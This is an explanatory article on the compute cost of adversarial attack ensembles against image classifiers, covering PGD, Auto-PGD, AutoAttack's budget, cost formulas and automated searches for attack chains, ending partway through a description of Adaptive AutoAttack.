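# The compute cost of adversarial attack ensembles and how to spend a limited budget

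## What an attack costs: passes, restarts and test points

An adversarial example is an input, usually a photograph, that an attacker has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. For example, carefully chosen pixel changes too small for a person to notice can make a classifier label a cat as a truck when it had recognized the cat before. Researchers have proposed many defenses, most of which train the classifier to resist these alterations, and they test the defenses by attacking them. One attack often fails where another succeeds, so careful evaluators run several, called an attack ensemble, and count a test image as broken if any attack succeeds. Each attack may run the model hundreds or thousands of times per image, and a thorough test can keep a graphics processor (GPU) busy for days. Evaluators who cannot run every attack at full length have to decide how much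 computation to use and which parts of the test to use it on.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives the usual definition of an adversarial example. Given an image that the classifier labels correctly, an adversarial example is a valid image that lies within a distance ε of the original, called the radius, and that the classifier assigns to a different class. The most common distance, ℓ∞, is the largest change to any single pixel value, so a radius of 8/255 lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to 8 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. This is the usual radius for CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs in ten classes. The usual radius for ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, is 4/255.

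Most evaluations start from projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put forward as the strongest attack that uses only gradients. Write *y* for the correct label and *L* for the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. PGD then repeats one update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{t}, y))\big)$$

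The attacker runs the model forward on the current image to get the loss, then backward to get the gradient, which shows whether to increase or decrease each pixel to raise the loss. Every pixel moves by a fixed step α in that direction (a quarter of the radius is a common choice). The projection Π then moves any pixel outside the allowed range back to the edge of that range. One such round is a gradient step, and it takes one forward and one backward pass. PGD often begins at a random point within the radius. Running it again from a new random point is a restart, which takes as many passes as the first run.

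### Why a small budget flatters the defense

A model's true robust accuracy is the share of test images that it classifies correctly at every point within the attack radius. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) notes that worst-case quantities of this kind are often computable in theory but usually intractable in practice. Evaluators therefore run attacks and report the share of images that the model still classifies correctly. A successful attack produces an adversarial example that can be checked, but a failed attack doesn't show whether no such example exists or the search missed it. The measured figure is therefore an upper bound on the true one, and any error from too little computation makes it too high.

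In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 defense made of several small networks working together. The defense's paper had reported 48.4% accuracy at a radius of 0.01. PGD cut that to 20% with 50 steps and to 10% with 250, and running the 250 steps three times per image cut it to 7%. For the images the model still classified correctly, the team switched to the B&B attack, which starts from a heavily distorted image that the model misclassifies and moves along the boundary between right and wrong answers towards the original. A few repetitions took accuracy to zero.

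Running PGD for more than 250 steps changed nothing. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps and checking whether the attack breaks anything more. This defense would have passed that check at 10%, even though the model had no robustness at all at that radius. An evaluator can conclude from the plateau that more steps of the same attack are a waste, but needs an ensemble to find out whether a different attack would do better.

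Restarts are harder to judge. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers, which suggests that a few starts are enough. But *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika, 2019) reports a CIFAR-10 model whose accuracy under attack was 57.4%, and 57.2% after 100 steps without restarts. An outside tester then ran 100 steps with 1,000 restarts and got 52.9%. He used 1,000 test images, so sampling error could account for a point or two of the gap, but probably not all of it. Restarts can matter even when the final losses are close together, because the model may classify some of those points correctly and others incorrectly. The attack with 1,000 restarts took 200,000 passes for each image that survived, or about 106 million for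 the 529 survivors.

A real attacker can take more steps than the evaluator did. Carlini and colleagues argue that few reasonable threat models allow an attacker 100 gradient steps but not 1,000, and they mention cases in which a million steps were necessary. The evaluator's hardware and patience set the step limit, so the limit shouldn't count in the defense's favor.

### Units of cost

Papers often report an attack's compute in gradient steps, which works well enough for comparing PGD with PGD but not for comparing different attacks. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) point out in *AttackBench*, a benchmark of more than 100 attack implementations, that some attacks make one forward and one backward pass per step while others add restarts or run an internal search. FAB differs modestly from PGD. According to *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019),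 which introduced the attack, each step takes two forward passes and one backward pass, and each restart ends with three more forward passes. A single 100-step run therefore takes 200 passes with PGD and 303 with FAB.

Score-based attacks use only the model's output scores. They make no backward passes, so counting gradient steps misses their compute. The unit for these attacks is the score query, which is one forward pass. Carlini and colleagues say that attacks without access to the model's internals may well take over 100,000 queries, while gradient attacks on the same images generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps. At 100,000 queries, the attack without gradients uses 50 to 500 times as many passes, counting each gradient step as one forward and one backward pass.

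Cinà and colleagues count forward and backward passes together and cap the total at 2,000 per image, equal to 1,000 steps of plain PGD. Under a cap, restarts can hurt an attack's results. One library's version of Auto-PGD (APGD, a PGD variant that adjusts its own step size) used five random starts by default, where the original code used one. In one setting, its score in the benchmark, which runs up to 100, fell from 90.9 to about 26 because the restarts used up the passes before the attack had tried smaller radii.

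Passes have blind spots of their own. A pass through a small network and a pass through one fifty times its size both count as one, so anyone comparing models needs floating-point operations, the number of elementary calculations in the pass. Hou, Gao and Liu (2025), in *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget*, write the cost of an attack as a sum over steps and, within each step, over the layers of the network. That is the accounting to use when an attack recomputes only part of the network at some steps. Counts of either kind also leave out how well the code runs. These are results from Cinà and colleagues on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ distance:

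| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes | Runtime (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 1,000 | 990 | 282 |
| BIM (nearly the same algorithm, another library) | 999 | 989 | 692 |
| APGD | 775 | 755 | 712 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 1,321 | 640 | 2,314 |

APGD makes about a quarter fewer passes than PGD but takes two and a half times as long. The Carlini–Wagner attack makes almost the same number of passes as PGD but takes eight times as long. The timings come from a shared computing cluster, so small differences mean little, but scheduling does not explain an eightfold gap.

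GPU hours are what the evaluator actually pays, and they depend on the machine, the code and the question. Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, timed attacks on 500 CIFAR-10 images with a single GPU. A heavy version of PGD took about 18 hours, a long Carlini–Wagner run 55 hours, and their own attack 150. DeepFool, the fastest and weakest, finished in under a minute. But PGD is a fixed-radius attack: it looks for any success within one given ε, and a new radius means a new run. The others are minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest change that succeeds, so one run covers every radius. At a single radius PGD is by far the cheapest of the three heavy attacks. At four radii it costs 72 hours and has overtaken Carlini–Wagner, and at nine it costs more than the 150-hour attack. (Carlini and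 colleagues suggest a binary search over the radius for each image, which softens this.)

### Adding up an ensemble

In passes, the cost of a whole ensemble is a sum over its attacks:

$$\text{cost} = \sum_i s_i \times r_i \times k_i \times p_i$$

Here *s* is the number of test points that no attack before attack *i* has broken. The number of restarts is *r*, or the number of target classes if the attack makes targeted runs, each pushing the image towards one chosen wrong class. The last two factors are *k*, the steps per run, and *p*, the passes per step. Some attacks add a small fixed number of passes, such as the three at the end of FAB.

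Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 test points correctly. The other 100 need no attack. Attack A is PGD with 100 steps, so it takes 1 restart × 100 steps × 2 passes = 200 passes per point. Attack B runs 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes, which takes 1,800 passes per point. Attack C makes 5,000 score queries per point. Three of the four attacks in AutoAttack, the ensemble that Croce and Hein introduced, have these sizes. In this example, A breaks 350 points and B breaks 50 more.

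| Attack | Survivors reaching it | Passes per point | Total passes | Points broken | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 200 | 180,000 | 350 | 55% |
| B | 550 | 1,800 | 990,000 | 50 | 50% |
| C | 500 | 5,000 | 2,500,000 | few | just under 50% |

Running the attacks in the order A, B, C takes 3.67 million passes, compared with 6.3 million for running all three on all 900 points. C runs last, when the fewest points are left to break, and takes about 68% of the computation. If it breaks five points, accuracy falls from 50% to 49.5%, and C uses 500,000 passes per broken point, against roughly 500 for A. Putting C first would be worse, because C alone would then take 4.5 million passes, more than the whole A, B, C sequence.

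The 500 points that survive B use 3.5 million of the 3.67 million passes, and the 400 that A and B break use the other 170,000. A good defense therefore takes more compute to test than a bad one. If A had broken all 900 points, the evaluation would have ended after 180,000 passes.

In measurements on real models, an even larger share of the computation goes to images that never break. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps on twelve defended models and stopped on each image as soon as the attack succeeded. The images that broke did so after a median of two or three steps. On one ImageNet model the full run took 29.1 million gradient steps, and the accuracy figures imply that only about 36,000 of those, one in 800, went to images that broke. Standard PGD code in three popular libraries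 (Foolbox, CleverHans and ART) does not check for success before the last step, so it would spend all 1,000 steps even on images that break early, and the same evaluation would take 38.7 million steps. Doldo and colleagues liken a 1,000-step test on ImageNet to 100 passes through the training set. With 1.28 million training images and 50,000 test images, the figure is closer to 40, which is still about as much computation as a training run for one attack on one model.

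### Skipping broken points

Cutting the passes from 6.3 to 3.67 million does not change the measured accuracy if the model is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same answer to the same input. Carlini and colleagues ask evaluators to score each image by the worst result over all attacks and then average over images. Under that rule, one successful attack settles an image's score, because the model will give the same wrong answer whenever it is shown the altered image again. The order of the attacks therefore affects the number of passes but not the final accuracy, apart from luck in the random starts. Scoring by image also gives a lower accuracy than taking the best single attack, because different attacks break different images. Against one CIFAR-10 defense, the strongest of Croce and Hein's four attacks left 20.44% accuracy and the four together left 18.50%.

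Evaluators who skip points that an earlier attack has broken can't report how each attack performs alone, since that requires running every attack on every point. They may also miss the smallest change that breaks an image, because a later attack may find a smaller one. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) abandons images that look hard to attack and that no attack has broken yet. This can overestimate robustness, because the next attack might have broken one of them.

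The argument for skipping no longer holds with a randomized model, which adds fresh noise each time it runs and so may misclassify an altered image once and classify it correctly the next time. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023), which proposes a defense of this type, points out that the classifier will almost certainly reject even an unaltered image at least once if it is evaluated often enough. If the chance of an error is 1% per try, 100 tries produce at least one error 63% of the time, so a long series of attacks lowers measured accuracy even if none of them works. To avoid this, the paper holds the noise fixed for each attack. Croce and Hein instead classify every adversarial example five times and average the results. They also average 20 gradients at every step to keep the noise from misdirecting the attack, which raises the passes per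 step from 2 to 40 and attack A's passes per point from 200 to 4,000.

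## 2018 to 2020: from budgets chosen by each paper to one fixed ensemble

Until 2020, each paper that proposed a defense chose its own number of attack steps and restarts, and these numbers varied widely. For example, the multi-targeted attack makes one PGD run towards each wrong class instead of a single run away from the correct one. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) uses 20 steps per class, or 180 gradient steps per image on CIFAR-10, with its nine wrong classes. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin, Martens and colleagues, 2019) ran the same kind of attack on its own CIFAR-10 defense with 180 restarts of 200 steps, or 20 restarts per wrong class, according to Croce and Hein. That is 36,000 gradient steps for each image that survives, 200 times as many, yet both papers report the result as accuracy under a multi-targeted attack.

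Qin and colleagues used 72,000 passes on each image that the model still classified correctly after the attack. The test set of 10,000 had 5,281 such images, so testing this one model took at least 380 million passes.

A separate run for each class can find attacks that an untargeted run misses. An untargeted run moves towards whichever wrong class currently scores highest, and it can stop while that class still trails the correct one, even if another class was within reach. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019) proves that targeted runs avoid this problem if the model is linear around the image and the set of allowed changes is convex. The lead of any one wrong class over the correct class is then a linear function of the pixels, so a run can't get stuck at a local maximum below the best one. One run per wrong class therefore finds the best attack, and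 nine runs are enough on CIFAR-10. The proof does not cover real networks, which are only roughly linear near an image, so the attack uses 20 restarts per class in case some runs get stuck.

Qin and colleagues also showed what a cheap test can do to a comparison. They attacked each of their models three times, with attacks that they labelled weak, strong and very strong. These are the results for three training methods on the same CIFAR-10 network at a radius of 8/255:

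| Training method | Weak (20 steps) | Strong (untargeted) | Very strong (multi-targeted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (trains on attacked images) | 57.94% | 55.26% | 49.79% |
| LLR (Qin and colleagues' method) | 56.44% | 54.95% | 52.81% |
| TRADES (trades some clean accuracy for robustness) | 53.03% | 51.65% | 50.53% |

Adversarial training ranks first under the weak and strong attacks and last under the very strong one. LLR ranks first only under the very strong attack, which takes 36,000 steps, so its inventors had a reason to run it. Researchers whose defense already looks best under 20 steps have little incentive to run a test that long.

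The gap between weak and strong tests can be much larger than this. When Qin and colleagues trained networks against attacks of one or two steps, the networks correctly classified about 84% of unaltered images but 0% after the multi-targeted attack. Such training makes the loss surface around each image jagged, so short gradient attacks fail even though adversarial examples still exist. Researchers call this gradient obfuscation or gradient masking.

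Even Qin and colleagues skipped the multi-targeted attack on ImageNet because, with 1,000 classes, it could take several days on 50 GPUs.

### Why step counts mislead

Croce and Hein found that a 1,000-step attack is not necessarily stronger than a 100-step one. They attacked models from two well-known defenses using PGD with momentum, which carries part of each move over into the next. They ran 1,000 steps at each of seven step sizes, from twice the radius down to a hundredth of it. The loss levelled off after a few steps and stayed there, except at extremely small step sizes, which did not end up with better results.

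The fixed step size explains the plateau. PGD moves every pixel by the full step at every iteration, so near a good point it overshoots repeatedly. A tiny step would let it settle, but only near where it started. Extending an oscillating run from 100 to 1,000 steps takes ten times the compute and brings almost no improvement.

Two evaluators can also spend the same number of passes and get very different results because they chose different step sizes. Croce and Hein ran PGD on 49 defended models with three step sizes, always with 100 steps and five restarts. On one CIFAR-10 defense, using a loss described below, accuracy after the attack was 61.40% with a step of a tenth of the radius, 53.79% with a quarter, and 38.23% with twice the radius. The largest step is close to a random search, and it probably won here because the defense had made the gradients useless for guiding smaller steps.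 On most other models, the largest step was the weakest attack, so no single step size is safe for every defense.

The choice of loss matters just as much. Most attacks used cross-entropy, the loss that classifiers train on. Write *z* for the model's output scores, *p* for the probabilities it derives from them and *y* for the correct class. The gradient of cross-entropy is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

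When the model is nearly certain of the correct class, *p* for that class is close to 1 and the rest are close to 0, so every term of the cross-entropy gradient is close to zero. The computer then rounds the gradient to exactly zero, and a pixel whose gradient is zero does not move, however many steps the attack takes. On one CIFAR-10 defense with 81.30% clean accuracy, every version of PGD with cross-entropy left accuracy at 78.94%. With the Carlini–Wagner loss, which is the best wrong class's score minus the correct class's score, the same number of passes left it between 40% and 42%. Croce and Hein also showed that dividing the model's scores by a constant restored the gradient without changing any predictions.

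### Auto-PGD: a schedule that fits the budget

Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD takes a number of steps, *N*, and plans the whole run around it. The update is PGD's with momentum. If η is the current step size, then

$$z = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{t}))\big)$$

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + 0.75\,(z - x^{t}) + 0.25\,(x^{t} - x^{t-1})\big)$$

(Here *z* is a provisional point, not a score.) The new part is how η changes. It starts at 2ε, so that one step can cross the whole allowed range, and the algorithm halves it only at certain checkpoints. Checkpoint *j* comes after a fraction *p* of the steps, rounded up, with

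$$p_0 = 0,\quad p_1 = 0.22,\quad p_{j+1} = p_j + \max\{p_j - p_{j-1} - 0.03,\ 0.06\}$$

With 100 steps, the checkpoints fall after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The intervals get shorter because the early steps are for exploring with big moves and the later ones are for refining.

At each checkpoint the algorithm halves the step size if at least one of two conditions holds. Write *w* for the step at which a checkpoint falls. The progress condition is

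$$\sum_{i=w_{j-1}}^{w_j-1} \mathbf{1}\big[L(x^{i+1}) > L(x^{i})\big] \;<\; 0.75\,(w_j - w_{j-1})$$

The left side is the number of steps that raised the loss since the last checkpoint. If fewer than three quarters of them did, the steps are too long. At the first checkpoint of a 100-step run, at least 17 of the 22 steps must have raised the loss for the step size to stay at 2ε.

The stall condition is

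$$\eta^{(w_{j-1})} = \eta^{(w_j)} \quad\text{and}\quad L_{\max}^{(w_{j-1})} = L_{\max}^{(w_j)}$$

where the subscript max marks the highest loss so far in the run. It holds when the step size did not shrink at the previous checkpoint and the run has set no new record since then. This catches a run that goes in circles. Such a run could climb on three steps out of four and lose it all on the fourth, which satisfies the progress test for ever without getting anywhere.

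After halving the step, the attack returns to the point with the highest loss so far, because smaller steps make the search more local and the best place for a local search is around that point. If the algorithm halved the step at all eight checkpoints of a 100-step run, the step would end at 1/128 of the radius.

Because the schedule scales with the number of steps, *N*, an evaluator has to choose *N* before the run starts. Croce and Hein ran Auto-PGD with budgets from 25 to 1,000 steps and found that the loss rises more slowly in longer runs but ends higher. Stopping a 1,000-step run at step 100 would therefore waste it, because the opening phase lasts until step 220.

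Croce and Hein measured the schedule's benefit on 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness by comparing Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD (three step sizes, with and without momentum), again with 100 steps and five restarts each. With cross-entropy, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. The comparison favors PGD, since an evaluator would have to run all six versions to find the best one. The average gain was small, though. Accuracy averaged 54.84% under the most consistently strong version of PGD and 54.00% under Auto-PGD.

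Changing the loss did far more. Croce and Hein proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR; logits are a model's raw output scores):

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{\max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here *z* again stands for the scores. The numerator is the Carlini–Wagner loss, and the denominator is the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. If a defense multiplies all its scores by a thousand, the factor cancels, so the scaling that weakens cross-entropy attacks doesn't affect DLR. Auto-PGD with DLR left an average robust accuracy of 48.53%, about five and a half points less than with cross-entropy for the same number of passes. DLR also did about a point better on average than the Carlini–Wagner loss. Its main advantage over that loss is that its worst failures are smaller, since the Carlini–Wagner loss was up to 21 points worse on individual models and never more than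 5 points better.

### What AutoAttack costs

AutoAttack combines Auto-PGD with two attacks that work differently, and fixes every setting. It has four parts:

- one run of Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, with 100 steps
- nine targeted runs of Auto-PGD on a version of DLR that aims at one chosen class, with 100 steps each
- nine targeted runs of FAB, the minimum-norm attack from the previous section, with 100 steps each
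- one run of Square Attack, with 5,000 score queries. Square Attack uses no gradients at all: it tries random changes and keeps those that help.

The nine targets are the wrong classes to which the model gives the highest scores on the original image. On CIFAR-10 that means all of them, while on datasets with more classes the fixed number stops the cost from growing with the class count. The choice of targeted runs was an empirical one. Croce and Hein compared nine targeted runs of Auto-PGD with five untargeted restarts on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet models, and the targeted runs gave lower accuracy in 35 of 36 cases, by as much as 12 points. (They also had nine runs to the other side's five, so not all of that is down to the targeting.)

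The passes for Auto-PGD and Square Attack are easy to count, but FAB's are harder. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* gives 303 passes per run. *fab base*, a copy of AutoAttack's FAB code that another project hosts on Hugging Face, uses the same number, though the passes differ slightly. Each step in the code takes three passes: one forward and one backward to compute the difference between two class scores and its gradient, and one forward to check whether the model misclassifies the new point. The code omits the three-pass search that ends each run in the paper, but each targeted run has three other forward passes: one to check the label, one to pick the target class and one to check the result.

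| Attack | Runs | Passes per run | Passes per surviving point | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 1 | 200 | 200 | 2% |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 9 | 200 | 1,800 | 19% |
| FAB, targeted | 9 | 303 | 2,727 | 28% |
| Square Attack | 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 51% |
| **Total** | | | **9,727** | |

A point that survives every attack therefore takes about 9,700 passes, less than a seventh of the 72,000 that Qin and colleagues used. Croce and Hein say that AutoAttack's budget is similar to the average in the papers whose defenses they tested. A few very heavy evaluations can raise an average a lot, so many of the papers may well have used less. Still, if the claim is roughly right, AutoAttack's results came mostly from using a normal budget better.

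### What the fixed budget found

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack with the same settings on 49 deterministic models from recent papers, and handled randomized defenses separately. For 48 of the 49, it gave lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for 8. Some of the original papers had used only part of the test set, which could explain small differences but not drops this large.

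The drops changed how the defenses ranked. AutoAttack cut one defense's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from a reported 68.7% to 36.45%, and another's from 66.9% to 26.93%. Mądry and colleagues' original adversarial training fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%, which made it more robust than several methods that had claimed to beat it. None of these results required an attack designed for the particular model. Croce and Hein note that even researchers who tried to follow the published evaluation guidelines had made mistakes, and they blame the lack of a protocol that works without tuning for each new defense.

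The one exception was Qin and colleagues' model. Its paper reported 52.81% robust accuracy, and AutoAttack left 52.84%, a difference of three images out of 10,000. The paper's attack used 72,000 passes per surviving image and AutoAttack used 9,727, so the extra passes made almost no difference. This is good evidence that AutoAttack's budget is about enough for models deliberately given a smooth loss surface, but much weaker evidence that it is enough for defenses that make gradients misleading.

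On many models, AutoAttack uses more compute than it needs. For the strongest CIFAR-10 model in the study, the targeted Auto-PGD runs alone reduced robust accuracy to 59.54%, and the full ensemble reduced it to 59.53%. FAB and Square Attack together used about 46 million passes on the images that model still classified correctly, and broke at most one more.

On other models, the expensive parts were essential. One defense made the classifier's output jump abruptly between nearby images, which ruins gradients. Targeted Auto-PGD left 32.34% and FAB broke nothing, while Square Attack, run alone, did about 12 points better than targeted Auto-PGD. On all nine models trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Square Attack got below the published figure by itself. Against a different CIFAR-10 defense, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left 89.48% accuracy, and the targeted runs then took it to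 zero. Croce and Hein measured how far each attack fell behind the best single attack on its worst model:

| Attack | Models (of 49) where it alone beat the published result | Largest shortfall against the best attack (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 21 | 89 |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 45 | under 12 |
| FAB, targeted | 39 | 59 |
| Square Attack | 17 | 70 |

The targeted Auto-PGD runs, which use 19% of the full budget, are clearly the best choice for an evaluator who can run only one of the four attacks. But nobody knows beforehand whether a new defense is one of those on which these runs fail by 12 points.

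The fixed budget can also be too small. Croce and Hein reran Square Attack on the defense with the jumping outputs, using 10 restarts of up to 10,000 queries each instead of one run of 5,000, or up to 20 times as many queries. On 500 test images, accuracy fell to 8.0%, compared with 18.50% under AutoAttack and 52.4% in the defense's original paper. They recommended AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defense and did not claim it was the strongest possible one.

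### Robust models cost more to test

AutoAttack skips test points it has already broken, so it needs more compute on more robust models. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) ran it on 30 defended models and reported the passes per point alongside each model's robust accuracy. AutoAttack used about 190 passes per point on a CIFAR-10 model with no robustness and about 6,690, or 35 times as many, on one with 67.8% robust accuracy.

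The cost breakdown predicts these numbers fairly well. Every image that the model classifies correctly at the start goes through the first Auto-PGD run, for 200 passes. If the model gets about 95% of the unaltered images right, that averages 190 passes per test point. Each survivor then takes another 1,800 + 2,727 + 5,000 = 9,527 passes. Rounding gives

$$\text{passes per test point} \approx 190 + 9{,}500 \times \text{robust accuracy}$$

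The line is this reference's own fit, and Scionis and colleagues do not give one. It is compared below with eight of their measurements, which cover the ℓ∞, ℓ2 (ordinary straight-line) and ℓ1 (the sum of the sizes of all the changes) distances.

| Dataset and distance | Robust accuracy | Line | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 0.0% | 190 | 192 |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 | 1.4% | 323 | 266 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ1 | 16.5% | 1,758 | 1,824 |
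| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 27.7% | 2,822 | 2,794 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 37.6% | 3,762 | 3,822 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 51.0% | 5,035 | 5,074 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 67.8% | 6,631 | 6,687 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 77.1% | 7,515 | 7,566 |

Seven of the eight are within 4%. The measurements also support the count of three passes per FAB step. If each step took two, a survivor would need about 8,800 passes and the last model's survivors would account for roughly 6,800 per test point, well below the 7,566 that Scionis and colleagues measured.

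The line is 21% too high for the ImageNet model with 1.4% robust accuracy. Robust ImageNet models misclassify many more unaltered images, and misclassified images need no attack. The one in Croce and Hein's study got only 63.4% right, which would lower the starting point from 190 passes to about 127. That difference is noticeable when few images survive the attacks, because the starting passes are then a large share of the total.

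The line should underestimate the number of passes when cross-entropy fails and the targeted runs break the images instead. Against the defense whose robust accuracy fell from 68.7% to 36.45%, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left 71.40%, so about 35% of the test images reached the targeted runs or a later attack before they broke. If the targeted runs broke all of them, at up to 1,800 passes each, they would add at most about 630 passes per test point to the 3,650 that the line gives.

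An evaluator also can't predict from the model alone how much compute a test will take. Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack on one CIFAR-10 model under all three distances. The model had 67.8% robust accuracy under ℓ∞ and 70.9% under ℓ2, and the tests took 6,687 and 6,983 passes per point. Under ℓ1, it had 10.3% robust accuracy and the test took 1,230 passes per point. A larger radius also reduces the number of passes, because the attacks break more images early. Evaluators therefore learn how many passes a test takes only when they learn the robust accuracy, which is one reason Scionis and colleagues build ensembles with a total number of passes set in advance.

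## 2020 to 2021: the cost of searching for an attack

Croce and Hein chose AutoAttack's settings once, so everyone else only has to run it. Other researchers wrote programs that choose the attacks automatically. These programs add a search cost, the computation spent finding an attack, to the run cost, the computation spent applying it to the test points. A search tries hundreds of candidates and discards nearly all of them. It can still be worthwhile if the attack it finds takes less computation to run than AutoAttack or breaks points that AutoAttack misses.

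Savings on run cost are easy to weigh against search cost. Let *S* be the search cost, *F* the run cost of the fixed ensemble on one model and *R* the run cost of the attack that the search finds. An evaluator who searches once and reuses the result on *n* models pays *S* + *nR* instead of *nF*, and saves compute when

$$n > \frac{S}{F - R}$$

Suppose that AutoAttack takes 12 GPU hours per model, the new attack takes 2 and the search took 72. The new attack saves 10 hours per model, so the total saving exceeds the search time by the eighth model. An evaluator who repeats the search for every defense uses *S* + *R* each time, or 74 hours instead of 12. Repeating the search is therefore worthwhile only if it finds stronger attacks.

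### Searching once: chains of attacks

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Composite Adversarial Attacks*, searched for chains of attacks, in which each attack starts from the image that the previous one produced, whereas each attack in AutoAttack starts from the original image. An early attack can bring the image close to the boundary between right and wrong answers, which makes it easier for the next attack to succeed. Between attacks, the algorithm shrinks the total change if it exceeds the radius. The output of every attack in the chain counts, so a chain is also an ensemble.

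For the ℓ∞ distance, each place in the chain can hold one of six attacks or nothing. Each attack has eight possible radii (up to the full one) and eight possible step counts. That makes up to (7 × 8 × 8)³, or about 90 million, chains of three. The search gives each chain *s* a score, and lower is better:

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -(\text{images that } s \text{ breaks}) + \alpha \times (\text{gradient steps in } s)$$

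The two terms measure an attack's strength and the compute it uses. Mao and colleagues set α to 0.001 for ℓ∞ attacks. Taken literally, this makes 1,000 extra steps per image worthwhile if they break more than one extra image among the 4,000 used in the search. Compute therefore matters mostly when two chains are about equally strong.

The search itself uses NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm for problems with several objectives. It starts with 20 random chains. In each of 40 generations it makes 10 new chains by recombining and randomly altering good ones, so it tests about 420 chains in all. Mao and colleagues compared it with other search methods on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model:

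| Search method | Search time | Robust accuracy under the best chain |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random chains | 8 hours | 52.09% |
| Reinforcement learning | 5 GPU days | 51.44% |
| Bayesian optimization | 5 GPU days | 50.02% |
| NSGA-II | 3 GPU days | 49.18% |

Plain PGD, with no search, reduced this model's accuracy to 51.95%, so the eight hours of random search gained nothing. AutoAttack reduced it to 49.25%. Three GPU days of NSGA-II search lowered it by only 0.07 points more than AutoAttack did, or seven images out of 10,000.

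The real gain was in run cost. The winning chain makes a multi-targeted run with 50 steps per class, another with 25 steps per class, and then 125 steps of PGD on the Carlini–Wagner loss. With nine wrong classes that is 450 + 225 + 125 = 800 gradient steps, or 1,600 passes for each survivor. AutoAttack takes 9,727, about six times as many, and Mao and colleagues also claim a sixfold speed-up. (They count 4,850 gradient evaluations for AutoAttack, which can't all be gradient steps, since its standard version takes only 1,900 of those.)

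They searched on one CIFAR-10 model and then ran the same chain on seven CIFAR-10 defenses. On all seven, it lowered accuracy further than AutoAttack did, by 0.07 to 0.68 points. A new search for each defense lowered accuracy by only another 0.1 points on average. On an adversarially trained ImageNet model, accuracy was 40.0% under AutoAttack, 38.3% under the reused chain and 38.2% under a chain from a new search. Few evaluators would consider that 0.1-point gain from a new search worth three GPU days.

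Reuse is harder to justify for unusual defenses. Most of the seven defenses are variants of adversarial training, and Mao and colleagues warn that a chain may not transfer from one defense to another.

Chaining made a much bigger difference in a contest with no fixed radius, where attackers could rotate an image, add fog or otherwise distort it. Two defenses scored nearly 100% against each attack separately and close to zero against the chains. Part of that drop probably comes from the larger total change, because a chain can add fog twice and then alter the pixels as well. Chains don't have this advantage under a fixed radius, which limits the total change.

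### Searching again for every defense

A reused chain can't adapt to a defense that works in a new way. Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, therefore run a new search for each defense. Their tool is called Adaptive AutoAttack, and it is a different method from the 2022 one of nearly the same name that abandons hard images. It searches over three things:

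- **The attack.** There are eight algorithms, from a single gradient step to Square Attack, along with their step counts, restarts and the number of noisy gradients to average.
- **The loss.** There are five, in targeted and untargeted versions.
- **The model.** Some defenses contain a layer that blocks gradients, such as JPEG compression. The tool can delete such a layer or replace its backward pass with a smooth approximation. It then attacks the altered copy and checks the resulting images on the real model.

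The search starts with the model. It tries each alteration with a default attack and keeps the copy that is easiest to attack. It then builds a sequence of three attacks, one at a time:

1. Set aside the points that the sequence has already broken, and draw 100 of the survivors at random.
2. Try 64 candidate attacks on those 100 points. A statistical model uses the results so far to suggest which settings to try next.
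3. Keep the best 16 candidates and run them on 200 points. Keep the best 4 and run them on 400. Add the winner to the sequence.

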